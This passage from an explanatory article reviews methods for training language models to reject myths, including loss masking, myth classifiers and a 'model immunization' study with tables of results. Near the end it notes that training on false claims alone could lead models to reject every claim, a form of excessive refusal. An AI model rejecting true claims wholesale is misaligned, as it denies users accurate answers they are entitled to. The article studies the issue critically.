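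Ye and colleagues found that the benefit depended on when the model was trained on the errors. They took a model pretrained on perfect solutions and fine-tuned it on the same texts with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Accuracy did not improve much, with or without masking. Full fine-tuning worked, but took about as much training as starting again. Slocum and colleagues also trained only a small set of added weights, so their experiments may underestimate what a model could learn from refutations during pretraining. The comparison is loose, however, because their model's pretraining data already included many refutations.

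### Marking the myth

Finding the words to mask is harder for myths than for insults or medical terms. Rathi and Radford trained their classifier on millions of labelled tokens and let it use the text on both sides of each word, since "virus" might refer to a disease or to software. On web pages, its F1 score was 0.894 out of 1. F1 combines the share of target tokens that a classifier finds with the share of its choices that are correct.

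A classifier for myths would need to detect whether a claim is false as well as what it is about. It would also have to distinguish "humans use only ten percent of their brains" from "humans do not use only ten percent of their brains", although most of the words are the same. This is easier on some pages, such as those on a fact-checking site where a program could mask whatever follows "Claim:". But corrections often repeat the myth in the middle of a paragraph, and Ye and colleagues note that masking an error is much harder when the error and its correction are intertwined.

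Marking errors do less harm with masking than with the unlikelihood loss. If a program wrongly marks "People use nearly all of their brains", masking only stops the model from learning to predict that correct sentence, while the unlikelihood loss trains the model to give it a lower probability. Rathi and Radford found that an imperfect classifier could still work well if they set it to mark more tokens and trained for longer. With myths, marking more tokens would also mask more of the corrections.

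### Training only on the reply

A simpler way to keep the myth out of the loss is to put it in a user's message and train the model only on a reply that refutes it. The first version of *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* appears to do this, in a method called model immunization. Its appendix describes training the model to produce the refutation when given the false claim as input. If the loss covers only that output, the method is equivalent to masking the claim.

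A later version describes an objective that penalises the model for reproducing the claim, which sounds more like the unlikelihood loss. But the researchers also describe the method as supervised fine-tuning on pairs of claims and corrections, which does not include such a penalty by default.

Even a loss computed only on the reply can cover the myth's words. After the training, when asked whether COVID-19 vaccines implant microchips, the model replied that they "do not contain microchips". If the replies in the training data were worded similarly, the loss still covered the claim in negated form.

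In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 500 false claims and their refutations, along with some questions with truthful answers. On 100 prompts designed to elicit misconceptions, the share of truthful replies rose from 60% to 78%. That is a gain of 18 percentage points, or 30% relative to the starting figure, though the researchers call it nearly 30% "absolute". Accuracy on 100 ordinary questions fell from 85% to 84%.

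The later experiment used 1,611 claims about politics, health and science, mixed with about 30,600 truthful questions and answers. Across four chat models, the average score on TruthfulQA rose from 40.1% to 52.5%, and the rejection rate on 200 false claims that were not in the training data rose from 45.8% to 76.0%. A model trained only on health claims rejected 84.2% of new health claims, 68.5% of science claims and 61.8% of political ones, so some of the effect seems to have carried over to other subjects.

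The researchers also varied the share of false claims in the training data for one of the models, Mistral 7B. MMLU is a general knowledge test.

| Share of false claims | False claims rejected | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 47.5% | 42.3% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 64.5% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 79.0% | 55.8% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 83.5% | 57.2% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 85.0% | 56.8% | 55.2% |

Shares above the recommended 5–10% add little and begin to harm general knowledge. At a share of 20%, the MMLU score is 3.2 points below the original model's, according to the project's table. The researchers report a drop of 1.9 points, but they measure it from the score at a 10% share.

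The rejection test has a more serious weakness. It contained only false claims, so a model that rejected every claim would score 100%. The training could encourage models to do this, since every claim paired with a correction was false and the truthful material consisted of ordinary questions and answers. The researchers mention the risk of excessive refusals but leave it to future work. Adding true claims to both the training data and the test would show whether the models had learned to tell true claims from false ones.

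These results can't show whether keeping the myth out of the loss made any difference. To find out, researchers could fine-tune two copies of a model on the same pairs, one with the loss on the reply alone and the other with the loss on both the claim and the reply. The test should include open questions, because every reply in the training data would follow a stated myth.
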